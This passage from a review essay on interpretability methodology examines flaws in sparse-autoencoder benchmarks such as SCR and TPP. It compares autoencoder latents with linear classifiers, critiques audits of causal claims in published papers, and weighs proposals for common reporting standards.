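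The results for TPP are harder to interpret. At the usual setting, its correlation with the quality of the directions was about zero. With 500 latents removed, that correlation was 0.60, but the correlation with how accurately the latents were active was −0.49. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP. This weakens SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, because SCR and TPP were two of the five tests on which they did best. Their results on the other three, absorption, editing and sparse probing, are unaffected.

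Artificial features have no names, and no language model uses them, so Chanin could not use them to check label scores or editing. Instead, he damaged a real autoencoder for Gemma. In one version, he shuffled the directions, giving each latent another's direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random numbers but kept the usual number of latents active. The scores below come from a smaller set of tests than the earlier scores.

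| Autoencoder | Sparse probing, five latents | Label score | Editing | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Label scores and probing results depend only on when a latent is active, so giving every latent the wrong direction did not change them. Steering a model with a latent requires the right direction, and a high label score is no evidence that the direction is right. Random weights got a label score of 0.694, slightly lower than always answering "inactive" would get.

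### Two small gaps

Korznikov and colleagues compared a fully trained autoencoder with partly random baselines. One baseline, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, scored 0.03 lower on labels and 0.01 higher on editing. Both gaps exceed Chanin's thresholds, which are 0.016 for labels and 0.004 for editing.

But the thresholds come from an autoencoder with a different design, for the same layer of the same model, and Chanin advises researchers to recalculate the threshold when precision matters. On a smaller autoencoder for that layer, the editing score had a standard deviation of 0.003. This gives a threshold of about 0.012, so the gap of 0.01 would be too small to count.

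The threshold for label scores also assumes a sample of 1,000 latents, while Korznikov and colleagues labelled 200 and ran the test once. When Chanin used 200 latents, the standard deviation was 0.010. His formula gives a threshold of about 0.04 for that value, so the gap of 0.03 would not pass. Korznikov and colleagues tested each latent on 100 passages instead of 14, which may have made their scores somewhat less variable.

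The thresholds also don't account for differences between training runs. Among the four Matryoshka variants, the seed accounted for 26% of the variation in editing scores and the variant for 25%. A gap above the threshold shows that two particular autoencoders differ on the test, but the better one may have scored higher because of its seed. Korznikov and colleagues reduced this problem for editing by using three seeds.

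Their argument holds whether or not the fully trained autoencoder is really ahead, because it depends on the gaps being small, and both are.

### Competing with simpler methods

SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with one another. To show that latents are useful, researchers also have to compare them with other methods that could do the same job. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat autoencoders on several of SAEBench's tasks.

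In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the source of the 113 datasets, Kantamneni and co-authors made this comparison by training some classifiers on latents and others directly on the model's activations. They included conditions that might favour latents, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. The classifiers trained on latents rarely did better. According to *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), latents had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, and possibly when examples were scarce.

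Smith and colleagues work on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make some practical task easier if they will eventually help with ambitious goals. They chose the task of detecting prompts from users who want to do harm. The test included new sources of prompts and new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). The team expected a classifier based on a few latents to generalize better to these, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

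The result was the opposite. A linear classifier trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but lost more accuracy on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. The reconstruction lost some of the information, since a linear classifier trained on reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, or 0.039 lower after the extra training.

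The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, citing its own negative results and those of others. Among the others was AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and co-authors. According to Chanin's summary, steering with autoencoder latents worked less well than prompting the model or steering with the average difference in activations between texts with and without a concept. Templeton and colleagues had tried using such differences on Claude with little success, but they computed them from only a few examples.

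AxBench's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". A 2026 paper responds to AxBench with the title *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*. Both claims can be true, because AxBench's result concerns the latents and steering procedure it tested, and a single procedure that beats the baselines is enough to show that autoencoders can outperform them. Anyone deciding whether to steer with latents would have to compare the specific procedures on the behaviour they want to change.

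### What a win or a loss shows about the latents

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed what can be concluded about autoencoders from the DeepMind result. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary of understandable latents might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary ones. For example, if harmful intent is expressed through 30 features and the dictionary has an accurate latent for each, a classifier restricted to five latents will still miss cases that a linear classifier, which can draw on all 30, would catch.

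Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that the size of the gap matters. He would have been content with a result slightly below the linear classifier's, but he thought a clear gap meant that either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the autoencoder had failed to find it. The post leaves both possibilities open, and the team had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform the classifier. Nanda added that the team changed its priorities because of many results, including known faults such as absorption.

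An earlier stage of the same project shows why beating other methods wouldn't prove that a latent's label is correct. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. Even if this latent had beaten every other method, the label "harmful intent" would have been false.

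### Finding concepts and acting on them

The question marks are also an example of what autoencoders may do well, which is to find concepts that researchers weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear classifiers, unless they had read through the data by hand. Peng, Movva and co-authors argued in 2025 that researchers should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can collect examples and train a classifier on them. Without a concept in mind, the researcher can't collect examples but can look for candidate concepts among an autoencoder's latents, which it learns without such examples.

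A latent can be useful for discovery even if it doesn't recur on retraining and the network doesn't use it. Researchers need the latent only to form a hypothesis, which they can then test directly, in this case by counting the question marks in each set of prompts. A successful discovery is therefore weak evidence that the latent is a feature of the network.

Simpler methods can also work for discovery. Kantamneni and co-authors found similar accidental patterns by reading the texts that scored highest on a linear classifier. Marks mentions a model-auditing exercise in which semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good alternative to latents. But when Smith and colleagues cleaned up their data, they also helped the linear classifier that then beat their latents, so their comparison somewhat understates the autoencoder's contribution.

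Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it. If a classifier relies on gender, for example, a person can read the labels of its latents and remove those about gender without any texts labelled by gender. SCR is based on this procedure but doesn't test it fully, because SAEBench chooses the latents with a classifier trained on gender labels.

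Later work found that deleting gendered words from the texts also does well on this task. Marks agrees that the task was easier than he had thought, which makes him less confident that the method will work on harder ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted that researchers would often lack the data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability. When they do lack it, the latents' labels matter much more than they do in discovery, because the person choosing which latents to remove has no labelled examples to check the choice against.

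## Audits of published papers and proposals for a common standard

Researchers often discover a weak claim by testing it directly, as Ma and colleagues did with latents for reasoning. Such tests take a lot of work and cover a few claims at a time, so they can't show how common a weakness is. Some researchers have instead reviewed a whole set of published papers using the same questions, and several groups have proposed standards for new papers.

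### Validation is not identification

In one of these audits, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers often confuse validation with identification. Validation shows that an experiment came out as an explanation predicted. Identification also requires that rival explanations predict a different result, and this depends on assumptions. Economists making causal claims usually state these assumptions near the start of a paper, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

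*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must be masculine or feminine, and it uses the masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that controls which form the model uses. In the researcher's data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is therefore active on exactly the sentences about doctors, and changing its value changes the gender in the translation every time.

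On these data, the labels "doctor" and "male" both get a perfect score on any test. If "doctor" is right, the model infers a person's gender from their profession, which is a bias. If "male" is right, the neuron only carries the person's gender, and its effect on the translation is not evidence of bias.

The evidence supports the label "doctor" only if nothing else in the data coincides with being a doctor, and here that assumption is false. More sentences of the same kind wouldn't help. A researcher who writes this assumption down can see what to test next, such as a sentence about a man who is a teacher. Lee and colleagues' test sentence, "The doctor is the man", can't distinguish "doctor" from "man" because it fits both labels.

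### Four questions about ten papers

Lin and Liu chose ten papers that cover several methods, including those by Bricken et al., Templeton et al., Makelov et al. and Huang et al. One person answered four questions about each paper.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Explicitly: 2. Implicitly: 8 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind the claim? | In a dedicated section: 0. Partly: 6. Not explicitly: 4 |
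| Does the paper include a test that could show the claim to be false? | Yes: 0. Only a check on how sensitive the results are: 3. No: 7 |
| Does it treat a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions separately? | Yes: 5. Partly: 3. No: 2 |

A validation metric here could be the effect of removing a component or a measure of how monosemantic the latents are. The two papers that kept validation and identification separate, one by Makelov and colleagues and one by Canby and co-authors on probing, both set out to show how validation metrics can fail.

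According to Lin and Liu, work on sparse autoencoders relies on four assumptions: the latents match the model's own features, no latent breaks down into simpler ones, each latent stands for one concept, and together the latents cover everything that affects the output. Lin and Liu write that Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. relied on such assumptions without formally stating them, and that Leask et al. later found evidence against the first two.

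Two other people then independently answered the same questions about 30 papers. Neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 papers treated a validation metric as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers in that area more careful.

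### How much the counts show

Lin and Liu selected the papers by hand and say that their counts don't estimate how common the problem is. The result for the 30 papers is weaker still, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year. They would have found no dedicated sections even if every paper had one in its main text. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts on the grounds that the abstract is the part most readers see. That is a reason to want assumptions in abstracts, but the count of zero still doesn't show whether the papers have dedicated sections.

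The count of zero for the first ten papers is stronger evidence because the coder searched the main text, but it mostly shows that such a section is not customary in the field. Six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions to some extent.

The coders of the 30 papers also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

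The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper stated its assumptions. Chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, so kappa was only 0.26. Kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper treated a validation metric as causal support. When another coder went through the 30 papers, kappa between that coder's answers and the settled ones was 0.08 on stated assumptions and 0.25 on causal support.

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a form readers can recognise. Vague coding rules could explain the low agreement equally well.

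The audit also misdescribes some of the papers. Lin and Liu write that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but Anthropic's own summary says that the features came from a one-layer transformer. This slip doesn't affect any of the counts. Others might:

- Lin and Liu say that Bricken and colleagues assumed their features couldn't be broken down. Yet Bricken and colleagues themselves reported that their latent for base64 split into three in a larger dictionary.
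- They classify Templeton and colleagues' paper as having no explicit statement of assumptions, although it warns that its results could mislead if the autoencoder groups concepts arbitrarily.
- They classify Huang and colleagues' paper as having no test that could show its claim to be false, although its purpose was to find out whether OpenAI's labels were false. They also say that it assumed single neurons were the right units, but Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons as well.

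Correcting these entries would move a few papers from "no" to "partly", but there would still be no paper with a numbered list of assumptions. Lin and Liu's argument also doesn't depend on the counts. In the translation example, a perfect score doesn't establish what the neuron means, regardless of how many papers make the same mistake.

### A second audit

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a larger audit, of 186 claims in 50 papers. It sorts claims into three levels: association (two things occur together), intervention (changing one thing changes the other on average), and counterfactual (what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different). The annotators compared the level of each paper's evidence with the level of its wording.

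Readers could take the wording of roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, a paper finds information about a concept in a layer's activations and says that the layer "encodes" the concept, which some readers will take to mean that the model uses that information.

The result depends heavily on how the annotators ranked such verbs. An author who writes "encodes" may only mean that a classifier can recover the information, and the paper attributes the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. The annotators' average confidence was 4.9 for claims without a gap and 4.0 for those with the largest gaps, but their confidence ratings barely agreed. The audit is good evidence that the field's causal language is ambiguous, but weaker evidence that half of its claims are exaggerated.

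### Two explanations of one mechanism

A real conflict between results is harder to fix than ambiguous wording. Lan and colleagues describe a conflict over how small networks perform the group operations they had learned, such as finding the single rearrangement of some objects that has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row. Chughtai and co-authors published one explanation in 2023, and Stander and co-authors published a contradictory one in 2024. Both papers passed peer review and seemed credible. A third team later showed that both explanations were partly right, and that the two sets of results weren't comparable because the experiments differed.

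A reviewer with a checklist would probably have passed both papers, because finding the conflict required comparing them, and resolving it required new research. Researchers still resolved it through ordinary publishing within a couple of years. The delay did little harm, but it could have mattered if a hospital or regulator had relied on one of the explanations in the meantime.

Other corrections never become papers. After Wang and co-authors published their account of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John, a researcher rechecked it with a different test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result appeared in a comment on a forum post, where people who read only the paper would not have seen it.

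### Disclosure and continuous review

The proposals for a common standard differ mainly in whether researchers should state something, test something, or keep checking after publication.

Lin and Liu mainly ask authors to state their claims and assumptions explicitly. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association, and should name the strategy that supports any causal claim. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each. Authors should test each core assumption, show how sensitive their results are to it, or state what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

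For the paper on Mary and John, that would mean listing the assumptions behind activation patching, including that the patch doesn't switch on a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues later questioned that assumption, so the list would at least have shown readers what to check.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform that supplements peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and small corrections there, and comment on individual plots or choices of metric. The community would gradually turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would also record which claims depend on which others. For example, when Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders shared a seed, this record could have flagged the claim that latents match between neighbouring layers.

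Lan and colleagues use an invented case to show why an audit may need to look closely at details. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors check the data, the patching method and the baselines, and reproduce the main plots without finding a serious fault. They then notice that the researchers had measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important parts turn out not to matter.

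For example, suppose a model gives "urgent", "non-urgent" and an irrelevant third answer a score of 2 each, so each has a probability of 33%. A patch lowers the third score to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of "urgent" rises to 47%, although "non-urgent" is still equally likely.

The platform doesn't exist yet. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need active users, and they haven't recruited any. They hope to attract reviewers by letting them build a public portfolio. Checking someone else's plot currently does little for a researcher's career, so the plan depends on employers and universities starting to value these portfolios.

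### Measuring five dimensions

Barez and colleagues call earlier proposals, including the one by Lan and colleagues, "largely conceptual." They propose measurements that papers can report, group them into five dimensions, and argue that no single dimension is enough.

| Dimension | Question | What to report for a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of changing the parts? | Agreement between each latent's score and the effect of an intervention |
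| Completeness | How much do the identified parts account for? | Reconstruction error and the share of the loss recovered |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new seeds, settings and wording? | How well latents match across seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The effects of latents on the target behaviour and on others |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Whether people and models describe a latent in the same way |

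Barez and colleagues accept that other metrics may suit some studies better and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Their formula for specificity shows that even a shared metric can give scores that aren't comparable. It divides the size of a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the sizes of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. Suppose removing a latent has an effect of 0.3 on the target and 0.1 on each control. Its specificity is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, with two controls, and 0.3/1.0, or 0.3, with seven. A researcher who checks more carefully by testing more controls would therefore report a lower score for the same latent. The formula would allow fair comparisons only if papers also agreed on the controls.

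### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee and colleagues ask for three properties instead of particular measurements. They want interpretability to be a way to evaluate models, and they connect each property to one use.

A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. Developers need falsifiable claims to fix a known fault, because they have to know whether they have found its cause. Lee and colleagues think many current claims do not meet this standard, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than changing some other feature.

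A finding is reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and still explains the model's behaviour on different data. Reproducibility matters when a model gives acceptable answers for bad reasons, as the translation model might, because the answers alone would not show the problem. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and co-authors in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to web text.

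A claim is predictive if it helps researchers anticipate which inputs a model will fail on before anyone has seen those failures. This is the most demanding of the three criteria, because a label can accurately describe a latent's activity without providing any information about the model's mistakes.

Many of these requests overlap, but they aren't independent, because Fazl Barez co-wrote this paper, the five dimensions, and Lan and colleagues' proposal.

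*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) proposes a similar checklist for research on explaining AI in general. Its requirements are precise definitions, falsifiable claims, tests of whether an explanation matches what the model does, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the real setting. The paper notes that earlier work has met each requirement, but that perhaps no single paper meets them all.

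A narrower proposal concerns the choices that researchers make during an analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) asks anyone who makes a claim about a circuit to list all the analyses that a competent researcher could defend, with a citation for each option, and to run them all. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to conclusion $c$, the researcher reports the share that supports the most common conclusion:

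$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

A regulator could then require, say, 90% agreement without deciding which analysis is best. The same idea could apply to labels. A researcher with three models to write the labels, two ways of choosing examples and four pass marks would have 24 analyses. If latents beat neurons in 18 of them, agreement would be 75% and the claim would fail. So far, the evidence for the protocol comes from one model and one task.

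### A paper that reports only label scores

Suppose a paper labels 1,000 latents, reports an average score of 0.85, and concludes that the network contains interpretable features. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the score shows only that the labels predict when the latents are active on new text. Each proposal would require more than this score.

| Proposal | What the paper would have to add |
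|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Its assumptions and a way to challenge each one, or a statement that it reports only an association |
| Lan and colleagues | A random control, several training runs, a search for cases where latents fail to activate, and interventions |
| Barez and colleagues | Results on the other four dimensions, comparisons with simpler methods, and failures |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Evidence that the latents recur and keep their meaning on other data, and predictions about the model's behaviour |
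| *Explanation Multiplicity* | The share of defensible analyses that reach the same conclusion |

Lin and Liu's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because a paper that replaced "the network contains interpretable features" with "the labels predict when the latents are active" would be exempt from the rest of it. The change would still be an improvement, since the new wording claims only what the paper tested.

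The paper meets Lee and colleagues' first requirement in a limited sense, since a label can fail a prediction test. But the test evaluates only the label, not the paper's conclusion about the network.

The fifth dimension of Barez and colleagues' framework is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. A label score may not even fully cover this dimension, because it usually measures whether another language model can predict when a latent is active.

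Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks can get label scores similar to those from trained networks, and the proposals also differ in whether they would have exposed this problem. Lan and colleagues recommend comparisons with random models. Barez and colleagues list random directions, single neurons and classifiers trained on known concepts as example baselines, but not a network with random weights, so a researcher who used only those baselines could miss the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* would probably not expose it either, because 24 analyses of a trained network can all agree without showing what a random network would score.

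### Cost and checklist-following

Stating assumptions takes almost no effort, and scoring labels takes fairly little. A random control and a second seed each require training another autoencoder, so adding both roughly triples the training compute. Barez and colleagues warn that evaluating all five dimensions may be too expensive for large studies, and that studies with people are slow, costly and subjective.

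Paulo and Belrose found that two training runs share fewer latents as dictionaries grow. Running the controls on a smaller dictionary for the same model would save money, but it would make the large dictionary look more stable than it is.

A required test can also be too easy to pass. To show that some components are necessary for a behaviour, Barez and colleagues recommend checking that removing them does more damage than removing the same number of random components. This works poorly for latents. If 32 of an autoencoder's 32,768 latents are active on a token, a randomly chosen latent is inactive 99.9% of the time, and removing it then changes nothing. Almost any active latent would therefore pass the test. Comparing with other active latents avoids this problem, but authors and reviewers wouldn't learn that from a form that requires only "a random baseline".

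Lin and Liu expect that some authors would fill an assumptions section with standard phrases, and want reviewers to reject assumptions that come without a real test or consequence. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor", and say that guidelines should be only one part of judging a study. Both remedies rely on reviewers who understand the experiment well enough to see what the checklist misses, but Lan and colleagues want guidelines partly to help reviewers and auditors who lack that understanding.

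### Whether standards are premature

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) defends qualitative work in interpretability by pointing out that young sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries and learn to measure later. Biologists discovered cells long before doctors could use counts of white blood cells in cancer research. Scientists knew about the lines in chemical spectra before Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons. If interpretability is at a similar stage, a fixed set of scores could direct researchers towards what they can already measure and away from what they haven't yet noticed.

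Without benchmarks, however, fashion and reputation may decide which ideas get attention. Well-known groups will find an audience for whatever they do, while others first have to defend their basic assumptions. Good results on a shared test would give a newcomer with an unusual method evidence to show sceptics. Sparse autoencoders give this argument some support, since Google DeepMind's team had already invested heavily in them by the time it reported its negative results in 2025.

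Benchmarks can also mislead a field by rewarding small improvements to existing methods or by measuring the wrong thing. Chanin, for example, recommends dropping two of SAEBench's eight tests. A journal that had required those tests would have pushed authors to improve scores that are poor measures of an autoencoder's quality.

Lan and colleagues agree that the field benefited from starting without rules, but think it now has enough experience to begin writing some. They propose drafts that researchers can keep revising, and argue that waiting would leave a larger and more varied literature to organize. They also expect guidelines for general techniques such as activation patching to outlast particular methods. Revisable drafts address the worry about fixing standards too early only if researchers do revise them, and reviewers may treat a draft as a rule.

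The case for waiting to standardize is much weaker for controls than for scores. Cells and spectral lines were qualitative discoveries, but other scientists could look for them with their own instruments. Researchers can likewise run a random control without an agreed metric, as Bricken and colleagues did partly by reading examples. Random controls also carry over from one method to another, since Adebayo and colleagues had already used them on saliency maps in 2018.
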